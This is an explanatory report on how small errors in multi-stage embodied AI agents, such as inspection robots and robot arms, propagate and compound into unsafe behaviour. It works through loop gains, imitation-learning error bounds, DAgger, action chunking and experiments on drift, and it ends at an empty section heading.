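# How small errors compound into unsafe behaviour in multi-stage embodied agents

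## What a multi-stage embodied agent is and how its stages feed each other

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts in the physical world, or in a simulation of it, through a body such as a driverless car, a warehouse arm or a delivery drone. Many of these systems work in stages. Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the surroundings, retrieval looks up relevant stored information, planning chooses what to do, and control turns that choice into motor commands. The resulting motion changes what the sensors pick up next, so the stages form a closed loop.

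Robot safety researchers often claim that small errors in such a loop can grow until the agent behaves dangerously, even if no part breaks. How far the claim holds depends on how the stages connect.

### One cycle of an inspection robot

One example of a multi-stage embodied agent is a four-legged robot that works in the basement of a large building. It has to walk from its charging dock down a corridor, photograph a gauge on the far wall, and return before its battery runs low. It carries a camera, a store of records from earlier patrols, a planner built on a language model, and a controller for its legs.

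A cycle starts with a camera image. Perception software compares the image with a map and produces an estimated state: the robot is 12 metres from the dock, facing the gauge, with a clear path and 60% of its charge left. Retrieval software turns that estimate into a query and fetches the stored records that match it best, perhaps a note from last week that the gauge is easiest to read from the left. The note goes into the planner's prompt along with the task and the estimate. The planner outputs a short instruction to walk six metres, keep left and take the photograph. The controller converts this into joint movements, the robot walks, and the camera takes the next image from wherever the robot actually ends up.

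The same cycle fits in a few lines of notation, with t counting the cycles and g standing for the task:

- oₜ = h(sₜ). The sensors produce an observation o from the true state s.
- ŝₜ = E(ŝₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Perception combines the last estimate, the last action and the new observation into an estimated state ŝ.
- cₜ = R(Mₜ, ŝₜ, g). Retrieval takes context c from the memory store M.
- pₜ = P(g, ŝₜ, cₜ). The planner produces a plan p.
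- aₜ = C(pₜ, ŝₜ). The controller produces an action a.
- sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The world moves to a new true state.
- Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, ŝₜ, aₜ). The agent writes a record of the cycle to memory.

The true state appears only where the sensors read it and where physics changes it. The agent bases every decision on the estimate ŝ. A single bad estimate therefore reaches retrieval, planning and control in the same cycle, and the last line stores it in memory, where it can remain after a better image corrects ŝ.

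*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes nearly the same loop for AI agents in general, including ones that only operate software, but adds a step in which a checker validates each proposed action before the agent executes it. The function f also matters because the same action can be harmless in one physical state and hazardous in another, as *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stresses. For example, an agent told to "walk six metres" can do so safely at the 12-metre mark but could fall if it starts at the top of a staircase.

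### Modular systems and vision-language-action models

In a modular system, engineers build the stages as separate programs with defined interfaces. *Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes Argos, a real four-legged robot similar to the example. It patrols a residential estate and looks for blocked fire passages, standing water and similar hazards. One program estimates the robot's position from laser scans and motion sensors, and another works out depth from a pair of cameras. A route planner connects the inspection points, and a local planner bends the route around pedestrians and parked cars. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, examines the photographs. The design also includes a memory of the current mission, past missions and lasting facts about the site. The software searches this memory by task, location, scene and progress.

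Yan and colleagues report small errors for single stages. Outdoors, the position estimate was off by less than 10 centimetres. The vision-language model detected between 85% and 95% of hazards, depending on the type, and the robot reached every waypoint in the reported trials. (They also give an overall missed-detection rate below 5%, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless they counted the two differently.) They describe a test for the memory but give no results yet. The single-stage figures do not measure how a position error affects later stages. In Argos, such an error could affect both planners and the event log, which use the same position estimate, and the memory search, which also uses location. The vision-language model has no part in steering, so a misread photograph leads to a wrong report but not directly to a wrong movement.

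A vision-language-action model (VLA) combines most of these stages in one neural network, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the breakthrough to RT-2, announced in July 2023. For RT-2, Google took a language model that also handles images and trained it to generate robot actions directly. Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia all use VLAs, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*. Inside a VLA, no separate program passes on a state estimate that an engineer could read and check. But there is still a feedback loop through the world, because each action changes the next image.

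Designers tend to bring separate stages back for long tasks. A basic VLA chooses its action from only the current image and the instruction. If the inspection robot photographs the gauge and turns round, the next image doesn't show that the photograph was taken, so the network has no basis for choosing between going home and going back to the gauge. *Cortex* (2026) identifies this lack of history as a severe limit on single-network VLAs in long tasks, and places a planner with its own memory above a fast action model. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise separates choosing subtasks from generating movement, and carries a written memory from one decision to the next.

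*HiMe* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows how the stages connect, in a robot arm system built from three models. The planner, GPT-4o, works from the instruction and recent images. The system encodes these as a query, retrieves the closest entries from memory, and has the planner revise both the memory and a list of subgoals. The second model, a vision-language-action model (VLA), receives only the current image and the active subgoal. In the experiments, it predicted ten actions at a time, and the arm carried out five of them, about half a second of motion, before the next prediction. A third and smaller model, the Sentry, checks progress at intervals and calls the planner only when the subgoal is complete or no longer valid.

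An error can pass from one stage to the next at each of these handovers. The VLA has no history to check a mistaken subgoal against. If the Sentry misses a problem, the old plan and memory stay in use. Ji and colleagues also gave the planner explicit operations for updating and deleting memories, reasoning that a store that only grows will end up with outdated and conflicting entries.

General-purpose models may reduce the number of stages again. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper without a lower-level robotics model. But Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is far too large to run on board, so a robot would probably still need a small local model as a second stage in case the connection fails.

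### What counts as an error

An error at a stage is a gap between its output and the output that the true situation calls for. For the inspection robot:

- **Perception:** the estimate places the robot 12 metres from the dock when it stands at 13.
- **Retrieval:** the best match in memory is a record of an identical-looking corridor one floor down.
- **Planning:** the plan allows enough charge for the walk out and too little for the walk back.
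- **Control:** a foot slips on a wet patch and the body ends up five degrees off its heading.

A stage with no fault of its own can still produce a wrong output. A planner that reasons flawlessly will produce a bad plan if the position it is given is a metre off, and testing the planner alone would never reveal the problem. Ma and colleagues formalise this point. They let one layer choose the best goal, a second the best path to that goal and a third the best motor commands for that path, each by its own measure, and observe that the combined behaviour can still violate a safety constraint. They attribute this to information lost at the interfaces between layers. For example, the controller receives a path but not the reason it keeps clear of a wall, so it cannot tell a harmless deviation from a serious one.

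### Faults and attacks

All four errors above can occur without an adversary. This report is mainly about such faults, which arise from weather, wear, ambiguity or statistical imperfection, but deliberate attacks can set off the same chain. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that fog, glare, dirt on a lens or a sensor slowly drifting out of calibration can corrupt an observation much as a laser aimed at the sensor can, and that the bad observation then takes the same path through perception and planning to the motors.

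The overlap is useful because security researchers have studied these paths closely, and their experiments show which ones exist. But attacks are weak evidence about everyday faults, because an attacker searches for the most damaging disturbance, while ordinary disturbances such as fog aren't chosen for the damage they do. An attack that changes the steering by altering a few pixels proves that the path exists, but we learn very little from it about how often an ordinary error takes that path or how large the error is when it arrives. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, excludes attacks and treats them as a matter of security.

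### The claim in five premises

The argument that small errors lead to dangerous behaviour is seldom set out in full. It needs at least these premises:

1. Each stage makes small errors even when it works as designed.
2. Stages pass their errors on without the uncertainty attached, so the next stage treats a guess as a fact.
3. The agent's actions feed back into its later inputs.
4. The loop sometimes amplifies an error instead of correcting it.
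5. Some of the states that result are both dangerous and hard to leave.

The first and third premises are almost undeniable. Argos supports the first, since it is a working system with good results and still misses some hazards. The third is just the definition of a closed loop.

The second describes a common engineering practice, which has exceptions. Ma and colleagues hold that modules rarely pass uncertainty on explicitly, so agents continue when they should slow down or look again. In Argos, however, the navigation modules report a confidence value or a failure code with their output, and the software drops obstacle readings that the sensors do not confirm. These signals help only if later stages use them well, which is a separate question.

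The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Feedback can shrink an error as well as enlarge it. For example, if the robot drifts to the left, the next image shows the left wall closer, and the controller steers back. The outcome depends on the gain, which is the factor by which one pass through the loop multiplies an error. The error grows if the gain is above one and fades if it is below one. A closed loop is therefore no evidence of amplification, and engineers usually close loops to suppress errors.

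Without the fifth premise, growing errors would cause failed missions but not accidents. A robot that gets lost and stops has failed safely, but one that drains its battery searching for the gauge and stops across a fire exit is a hazard that can no longer move itself. Kim and colleagues describe a loss of recoverability, meaning the agent has reached a state from which it can no longer reliably prevent harm or get back on track. The stronger form of the premise is that such a state can be an attractor, a state the system returns to from all nearby states.

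### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

Ma and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. In a February 2026 survey, they attribute failures in embodied systems to mismatches between the parts, rather than to weaknesses in language models or the classical flaws of computer-controlled machinery. One of their four main conclusions is that errors "propagate and amplify" across the loop from perception to action, which they offer as an explanation for why many failures occur without any single component failing badly. Their support for this is qualitative. For instance, they cite work on language-guided grasping in which accuracy in locating the named object fell sharply when something partly hid it, and they reason that a small mistake of this kind can shift the inferred goal enough to trigger a wrong plan. This is a plausible account of how an error changes form between stages,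 but it does not give a ratio between the initial error and the resulting one.

Feng and colleagues distinguish four kinds of amplification, which work through data, control, timing and feedback. They write that the agent may end up operating on a "coherent but false state", so that its actions are consistent with the software's internal state but unsafe in the physical world. They also cite experiments in which faults had very uneven effects at different levels of a system, which suggests that some errors do not spread beyond where they start. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 500 papers, largely about attacks and defences, and also write that perception errors propagate and amplify. In their example, a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then an unsafe plan, then a dangerous action.

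That illustration shows propagation, but much less clearly amplification, and the surveys tend to use the two words interchangeably. A one-metre position error that reaches the legs as a one-metre error has propagated through every stage with a gain of exactly one. A staircase at that spot may make the harm far out of proportion to the error, but the loop has not made the error any larger.

Kim and colleagues write more cautiously that small early errors "may" compound, in the caption to a figure they label a motivating illustration. They also sort the evidence behind safety claims into formal proofs, statistical bounds and observed results. Their scheme is meant for claims that a robot is safe, but it applies equally to claims that one is dangerous. By that standard, the surveys assert amplification more often than they measure it.

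Part of the reason is practical. Li and colleagues acknowledge that current simulators poorly capture how perception, control and interaction affect one another, and nobody can responsibly test the worst cases on real people. Feng and colleagues ask that evaluations of chained failures record how far an error travelled, where an intervention stopped it and whether the system recovered. An experiment to settle the fourth premise would also have to introduce an error of known size at one stage and measure it again after each pass through the loop.

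## Compounding drift: how errors grow over time

In compounding drift, earlier errors cause later ones, so the gap between what an agent does or believes and what it should do or believe grows over time. Two other patterns can look the same from outside. One is a single large error, as when an inspection robot misreads its floor number once and walks down the wrong corridor. The other is a small, independent chance of failure at every step. A robot that has a 99% chance of completing each of 100 steps finishes the whole run only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366), but none of its failures causes another.

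A success rate that falls as tasks get longer is not enough to show that errors compound, because independent failures produce the same decline. An engineer can test for compounding by correcting an early error by hand and watching the rest of the run. If the agent is drifting, many of the later failures disappear, whereas independent failures stay as frequent as before.

### The error recursion

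The simplest model of drift needs only two numbers. Let e(t) be the error after t steps, g the gain of the whole loop, and ε the new error that each step adds:

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + ε

Suppose the inspection robot starts in the middle of its corridor, with zero error, and every step adds one centimetre of sideways error, so ε = 0.01 metres. Each step also multiplies the existing error by the gain g, which includes the effect of the robot's steering in response to that error. After t steps, the error is ε(gᵗ − 1)/(g − 1), or εt if g is 1.

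| Gain | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.1 m | stays at 0.1 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 1 m | grows by 1 cm a step |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | about 1,378 m | grows by about 10% a step |

With a gain of 0.9, the robot corrects a tenth of its existing error at each step. The error levels off at ε/(1 − g) = 0.1 metres, where that tenth equals the centimetre of new error added at each step. With a gain of 1, the robot corrects none of its existing error, so the total grows by a centimetre per step. With a gain of 1.1, the robot's own response increases the existing error by a tenth at each step.

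Real systems saturate when the robot hits a wall or a motor reaches its limit. In the third case, the error passes one metre at step 26, and the equation stops describing the robot at about that point. The figure of 1,378 therefore indicates loss of control, not how far the robot would drift.

After ten steps, the three robots are still within ten centimetres of one another, so a short test could easily miss the difference between a loop that stays safe indefinitely and one that is about to fail.

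The model also rests on the assumption that each new error pushes in the same direction, as it would with a badly calibrated camera. If the errors fall to the left and right at random, they partly cancel, and with a gain of 1 the typical error after 100 steps is 10 centimetres instead of a metre. With a gain above 1, random errors still compound, because the loop enlarges whatever imbalance the first few leave.

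### Imitation learning and the square of the horizon

Most of the theory about drift comes from imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a policy (a rule that turns an observation into an action) to recorded pairs of observations and expert actions. The recordings cover only the states the expert reached. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which produces observations absent from the demonstrations. The policy is then more likely to err again.

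In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how much worse than an expert a policy that imitates it can perform. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound for a policy that departs from the expert's action with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. If any single step incurs a penalty of at most 1, the policy's total penalty over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

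The expected loss can grow with the square of the task length, T, because the policy has about T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε. In the worst case it never recovers, and each of the remaining steps, up to T of them, adds 1 to the loss. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the expected loss, whereas independent mistakes would only double it.

Errors do grow this fast in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a sequence predictor uses its last output as its next input. With a 1% error rate on correct inputs, a sequence of 100 predictions would average one mistake if mistakes were independent. The formula for the example gives about 29, because a wrong output makes the next one wrong too, until a second error cancels the first.

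But T²ε is an upper bound, derived by assuming that every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. A policy that usually recovers from its mistakes does much better.

### What DAgger changes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects corrections in the states where the learned policy actually ends up:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
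2. Run that policy and note every state it reaches, including the ones its mistakes lead to.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

The extra cost is now at most about uTε, which grows in proportion to the horizon T if u stays fixed. ε is the best available policy's error on the combined data, which can be higher than its error on the expert's recordings alone. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. One task on which DAgger outperformed earlier methods was a racing game, where u is small because a good driver can usually steer back onto the track within a few steps.

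If even the expert could not recover from an error, such as a wrong step at the top of a staircase, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The guarantee is thus weakest for the errors that matter most for safety. Collecting the corrections can also be dangerous, since an imperfect policy has to bring the robot into bad states before anyone can label the actions that would recover from them.

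### When the horizon penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They trained the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. This loss is already standard for language models. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall in total reward is then at most

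8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the algorithm chooses between, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The horizon doesn't appear anywhere. An older analysis of behaviour cloning had an additional factor of H, their symbol for the horizon.

The proof is about whole runs instead of single steps. Until the policy and the expert first disagree, they visit the same states. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same in training, where the states come from the expert's run, as in operation, where they come from the policy's. With enough demonstrations, that chance is small for the entire run, however long it is.

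The result depends on several conditions that matter for robots. The set of candidate policies has to include the expert's own. The policy has to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern ones do. The total reward has to stay fixed as the task gets longer, for example one point for photographing the gauge. If each step earns its own reward, R and the shortfall both grow, but only in proportion to the horizon. If the expert also acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

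Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the first two conditions, no online method, including DAgger, can improve on this in general. They still expect online corrections to help in practice, for instance when no candidate policy matches the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

The theorem shows only that the first departure from the expert is rare. It does not show that errors shrink afterwards, and it would hold even if every departure ended in a crash.

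### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Foster and colleagues' proof counts an action as right only if it matches the expert's exactly, which suits a game with a few buttons. A robot arm chooses positions or forces from a continuous range, and a learned policy almost never reproduces the exact value. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a case in which a policy trained on n samples comes within about 1/n of the right action but is never exactly right. Measured by exact agreement, the policy is wrong at every step, so neither the quadratic bound nor the horizon-free one is useful.

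Error growth depends on the size of each discrepancy and how the loop changes it. Simchowitz and colleagues chose conditions that look very favourable, with a smooth, deterministic expert and a stable physical system. Their definition of stability is strict. If two copies of the system start a distance d apart and receive the same inputs, the distance between them after t steps is at most C·ρᵗ·d, with ρ below one. The effect of any difference in inputs must fade at the same rate. The system is stable in this sense both when it runs without control and when the expert controls it.

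Even so, they proved that on some tasks the error of every sufficiently simple imitator in operation grows exponentially with the horizon H, the number of steps. The error is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ·εₙ, where εₙ is an error that some algorithm can achieve on the demonstration data. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

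#### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two physical systems, each with its own expert, that look identical in the demonstrations. Each system's state has two coordinates. In the demonstrations, both experts respond in the same way to errors in the second coordinate. Near the target, neither expert makes an error in the first coordinate, so the demonstrations never show how to respond to one there.

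An imitator has to pick some response to such an error anyway. Call its strength a. Once the imitator has copied the expert's handling of the second coordinate, an error in the first is multiplied at each step by 1.2 + a in system A and by −0.95 + a in system B. (These figures come from setting a free parameter in the construction to 0.2.) The gain is the size of that number, ignoring its sign:

| Imitator's response | Gain in system A | Gain in system B |
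|---|---|---|
| Same as expert A (a = −1.2) | 0 | 2.15 |
| Same as expert B (a = 0.95) | 2.15 | 0 |
| No response (a = 0) | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| Best compromise (a = −0.125) | 1.075 | 1.075 |

No choice of a brings both gains below one in magnitude, because 1.2 and −0.95 are more than two apart. Even with the best choice, an error of one millimetre grows past one metre after 96 steps. The initial error comes from another part of the construction, where the expert follows a complicated function that an imitator can only approximate from limited data.

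Both systems are stable without control, so an imitator that did nothing would be safe in either. System A settles because its second coordinate pulls the first one back, and copying the expert cancels that pull. In the paper's experiments on a system of this type, random actions led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies. During training, ordinary behaviour cloning's error in operation rose while its error on held-out demonstrations, the usual test score, fell.

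#### What the theorem assumes

The result covers any algorithm that learns only from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as these conditions hold:

- The algorithm doesn't know the dynamics and can't try anything out. If it knew them, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable.
- The policy is smooth and has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.
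- The demonstrations stay within a narrow set of states.

It is also a worst-case result. The proof shows that such tasks exist by constructing one, so we can't infer from it how often a warehouse arm will meet anything similar. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a harsher result for systems that are unstable without control, where the error can grow like 2ᴴ up to a ceiling, and no choice of policy avoids this if the algorithm has only the expert's recordings.

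### Ways around the lower bound

Each of the theorem's three conditions suggests a way to avoid its result. One is to let the learner interact with the expert, since the theorem covers only algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recordings. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies a quite different continuous system, a plasma. It shows that errors can grow exponentially when behaviour cloning controls the plasma, and that keeping the error low on the states the learned policy itself produces, as DAgger tries to do, reduces this to polynomial growth.

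#### Richer policies

A policy with memory can work out which system it is in. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional system in which the only unknown is whether the state flips its sign at each step. The policy takes one action, compares the state before and after, and cancels the error from then on. A policy without memory can instead choose at random between the two possible corrections. It eventually picks the right one and the error drops to zero, but the error can become large on the rare runs where it keeps guessing wrong.

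Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can randomise differently in different states. They did better than ordinary behaviour cloning in the paper's simulations. Memory is harder to use in practice than this example suggests, because a policy that takes in a long history needs far more training data.

#### Action chunking

Nearly all current robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out some or all of it before using a new observation. HiMe's arm, for example, carries out five actions at a time, so it acts for half a second without looking. Despite this gap, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially.

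The argument depends on the system being stable without feedback. In the example with systems A and B, the physics alone would shrink an error, but the imitator's constant reactions enlarge it. During a chunk, the imitator doesn't react, so the error can shrink. As a rough illustration, suppose that each new look at the scene can enlarge an error fivefold and that the physics then removes 10% of it per step. With chunks of 16 steps, the gain from one look to the next is 5 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.93, so errors shrink over time. With chunks of 15 steps, the gain is just above one, so they grow.

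Zhang and colleagues show that the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. Beyond that length, the error in operation is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The result requires a policy that would be stable on the dynamics it implicitly assumes, even if those dynamics are wrong.

Experiments agree with the stability condition. On a simulated task of hanging a tool on a frame, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while only predicting longer chunks made little lasting difference. In that setup, the policy outputs target positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, which makes the combined system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this kind of stability, chunking made performance much worse. The low-level controller's settings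 may also matter. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the controller's stiffness and damping affect the spread of prediction errors through a run.

Limiting drift may not be the main reason chunking works in practice. The usual explanation, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to compound. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) with "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, yet on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks, it succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the chunked policy and 68.9% for the ordinary one.

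Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of this to drift. An older observation comes from a point where the robot had strayed less, so it looks more like the training data. They prove that under smooth, deterministic dynamics, the worst-case error of an ordinary policy can grow like 2ᴴ over H steps, while chunks or delays of k steps reduce this to (k+1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, this lowers the worst case from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰. Both numbers are far beyond the point where error saturates, so they are useful only for comparing the two worst cases.

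The other causes have little to do with drift. Human demonstrators pause, for example when they grip a drawer handle, and a policy that receives only the current image has no information about how long the pause has lasted. A chunked policy also learns to predict each action from many different earlier moments, which makes it behave like an average of several models. This seems to matter on harder tasks such as tool hanging, where the success rates were 28.0% for the ordinary policy, 51.6% for the delayed one and 75.2% for the chunked one. The gains from chunking are therefore a poor measure of how much errors were compounding without it.

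#### More spread-out data

The imitator in the two-system example fails because nobody showed it how to correct an error in the first coordinate. Demonstrations that include such errors solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough, even when the system is unstable without control.

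Zhang and colleagues turn this into a method for collecting demonstrations. While the expert operates the robot, a program adds random noise to each action before the robot carries it out, but records the action the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small disturbances. Part of the data (half, in the theorem) should be noise-free demonstrations, because noise also pushes the robot away from the paths it should learn. If the expert keeps the system stable and everything is smooth, the error in operation is at most proportional to the horizon times the error on this mixed data.

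Plain random noise is enough because the system amplifies it most in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data cover those directions best. On HalfCheetah, the method performed about as well as DAgger and didn't require running a half-trained policy. According to the paper, random disturbances may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. They could also be dangerous when a robot is carrying boiling water.

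### Does feedback usually correct errors?

People usually close loops to suppress errors, and this works when the loop has been designed and tested for stability, but it doesn't automatically work for learned policies. A human demonstrator who sees the gripper drifting will correct it, so the loop of human and robot has a gain below one. Behaviour cloning copies what the human did on the demonstrated path but only weakly constrains what the policy does off that path, where it needs to make corrections.

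Goyal (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, using an experiment close to the one needed to settle whether loops amplify errors. He used twelve simulated manipulation tasks, from lifting a block to opening kitchen drawers. At each of many thousands of states, he added an error to one action, about as large as the policy's typical mistake, and compared the disturbed run with an undisturbed one. The robot either played back the remaining actions without new observations or had the policy choose a new action at every step. For each state, he counted the gap between the runs as clearly growing or shrinking only if the fitted trend amounted to at least a doubling or halving over the measured period, usually 24 steps.

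Without feedback, the error showed no clear change at most states, and at the rest it grew much more often than it shrank. On human demonstrations of lifting a block, it clearly grew at 21% of states and clearly shrank at none. Across the four tasks with human demonstrations in one of the benchmarks, Goyal's median growth rates correspond to gains of 1.009 to 1.026 per step, with the highest on the tool-hanging task. Over 24 steps, gains of this size would enlarge an error by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9.

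Feedback helped, but less than the objection assumes. Choosing a new action at every step often stopped the error from clearly growing, but rarely made it shrink. The policies clearly shrank the error at only 3 to 88 states per task. This is consistent with a loop whose gain is near one, in which new errors accumulate but old ones don't grow rapidly.

The growth also didn't last. When Goyal fitted only the first 8 steps instead of 24, the share of states showing clear growth in the block-lifting task rose from 21% to 70%. The disturbed run separated quickly from the undisturbed one and then stayed at a roughly constant distance. Extrapolating from the first few steps would therefore badly overestimate the final error.

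These numbers are limited evidence about safety. Each trial had a single added error, so Goyal didn't measure how successive errors combine. The distance between two runs also doesn't measure harm, because a gripper that approaches a mug from a slightly different angle may still pick it up. The results still contradict the idea that learned policies reliably correct their own errors, and they give little support to the idea that errors grow exponentially without limit in ordinary manipulation.

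#### The condition on the gain

With feedback, an old error dies out in the long run if the gains over each repeated stretch of operation multiply to less than one, even if the gain exceeds one at some steps. Suppose a robot crosses open floor for nine steps with a gain of 0.9, then takes one step through a doorway, where the gain is 2. Over the ten steps, an old error is multiplied by 0.9⁹ × 2 ≈ 0.77, so it shrinks. If the gain in the doorway is 3, the product is about 1.16, and the error grows each time the robot repeats the stretch. In a system with several coordinates, errors have to shrink in every direction, and the example of systems A and B shows how a single neglected direction can spoil an otherwise accurate policy.

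A robot can be unsafe even with a gain below one, because the error settles at ε/(1 − g), which may exceed the margin to the nearest hazard. With one centimetre of new error per step and a gain of 0.99, the error settles at one metre, which is too much for a robot in a narrow corridor even though its loop is stable. Whether the error stays within the margin can change with the weather or the floor surface. The gain of the whole loop also depends on how each stage passes errors to the next.

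### Language agents that lose track of the world

Besides errors in position or movement, an agent can accumulate errors in its beliefs, particularly if its planner keeps a written record of what has happened. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) studies agents that keep a plain-text description of their situation and update it after every step. It measures drift as the proportion of facts about the true state that the description omits or gets wrong.

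The experiments used gemma-2b-it, a small language model from Google, on two tasks in simulated text environments. In the first, the agent had to complete a series of subtasks in a fixed order, such as collecting data and then analysing it. In the second, it also had to keep track of resources that could become unavailable without any action on its part. The descriptions matched the true state well at the start. Discrepancies then appeared and persisted for some time before the tasks failed. An agent that could see more of its earlier text did no better.

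This is evidence that a written record can become wrong and stay wrong, but it is weaker evidence that errors compound. Some facts changed without the agent being told, so its record could become outdated even if it had made no earlier mistake. The paper's "cumulative drift" is the sum of the discrepancy over all steps, so it keeps rising even if the same single fact stays wrong throughout. To show compounding, the experimenters would have to correct one wrong entry and check whether fewer errors followed. They also judged the coherence of the agent's reasoning partly by its length, which is a crude measure. Larger models may keep much better records.

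A robot differs from these text agents in ways that could help or hurt. Its camera gives it a new view of the world several times a second, so a wrong belief about an obstacle straight ahead may not last long. For things out of view, such as whether it has already photographed the gauge or locked a door two floors down, it can rely only on its record. If the planner rereads a wrong entry at every step, it may make further mistakes, since language models can be misled by their own earlier errors. A false entry that nothing checks therefore has a gain of at least one in the recursion.

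## How an error in one stage becomes the input of the next

An error propagates between stages when a wrong output from one stage makes the output of a later stage wrong too. This can happen without feedback. If the inspection robot's perception software mistakes a glass door for an open passage, the planner routes the robot through it and the controller starts the legs moving, all in one cycle and perhaps within a second. Compounding drift builds up over many cycles, and a robot can have either problem without the other. Lowering the gain of the whole loop would not stop a robot from walking into the glass on its first cycle.

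A crash report that records a misread object, a bad plan and a collision is evidence that an error propagated from one stage to the next. To show that errors also grew, the report would have to include evidence that the agent's own actions made its later errors larger.

### Gains along the chain

Each stage has a gain, the size of its output error divided by the size of its input error. Stages that extrapolate tend to have high gains. For example, a stage that predicts a person's position three seconds ahead turns a speed error of 0.2 metres per second into a position error of 0.6 metres.

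The gains of successive stages multiply. Suppose three stages have gains of 1.5, 2 and 1.5. None of them more than doubles the error, but the product is 4.5, so an error of 10 centimetres at the start becomes 45 centimetres at the end. Now suppose the last stage is a controller with its own short-range distance sensor, which lets it remove nine tenths of the error it receives. Its gain is 0.1, so the product falls to 0.3 and the robot ends up 3 centimetres off.

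Stages also add errors of their own. If e is the error that enters the chain and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the errors that the three stages add, the error at the end is

g₃(g₂(g₁e + ε₁) + ε₂) + ε₃

A low g₃ shrinks every error except the last stage's own, whereas a low g₁ shrinks only the error that came in at the start. This is a good reason to put a check close to the motors, although no later stage can correct that check when it is wrong.

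The arithmetic works only for errors that have a size. Many perception outputs are labels, which are either right or wrong, and many planning rules have thresholds. A one-centimetre error in an obstacle's estimated position usually changes nothing, but it can change the whole plan if it puts the obstacle inside the robot's lane. For stages like these, it is more useful to measure how often a wrong input leads to a wrong output. If that happens 80% of the time at each of three handovers, about half of the original errors reach the motors (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If one of the handovers passes on only 10%, the share drops to about 6%.

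### How errors get through a handover

A stage often passes on its best guess without its uncertainty. The perception software might assign a 55% chance to an open passage and 45% to a glass door. If it outputs only "open", the planner has no reason to slow the robot down. If the planner received both numbers, it could have the robot approach slowly and take another image, and the same perception error would probably do no harm.

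In other cases, a later stage receives the correct information but discards it. Tracking software estimates how an object is moving from its past positions. If the software deletes those positions whenever the object's label changes, one wrong label erases several seconds of good measurements.

Safeguards can also act on a wrong diagnosis, because an emergency routine depends on its inputs like any other stage. Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible for a driverless car, but not if a person is under the car. These errors are particularly dangerous because a safeguard usually overrides the normal plan, and few stages come after it to catch the mistake.

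### Measuring the spread of errors

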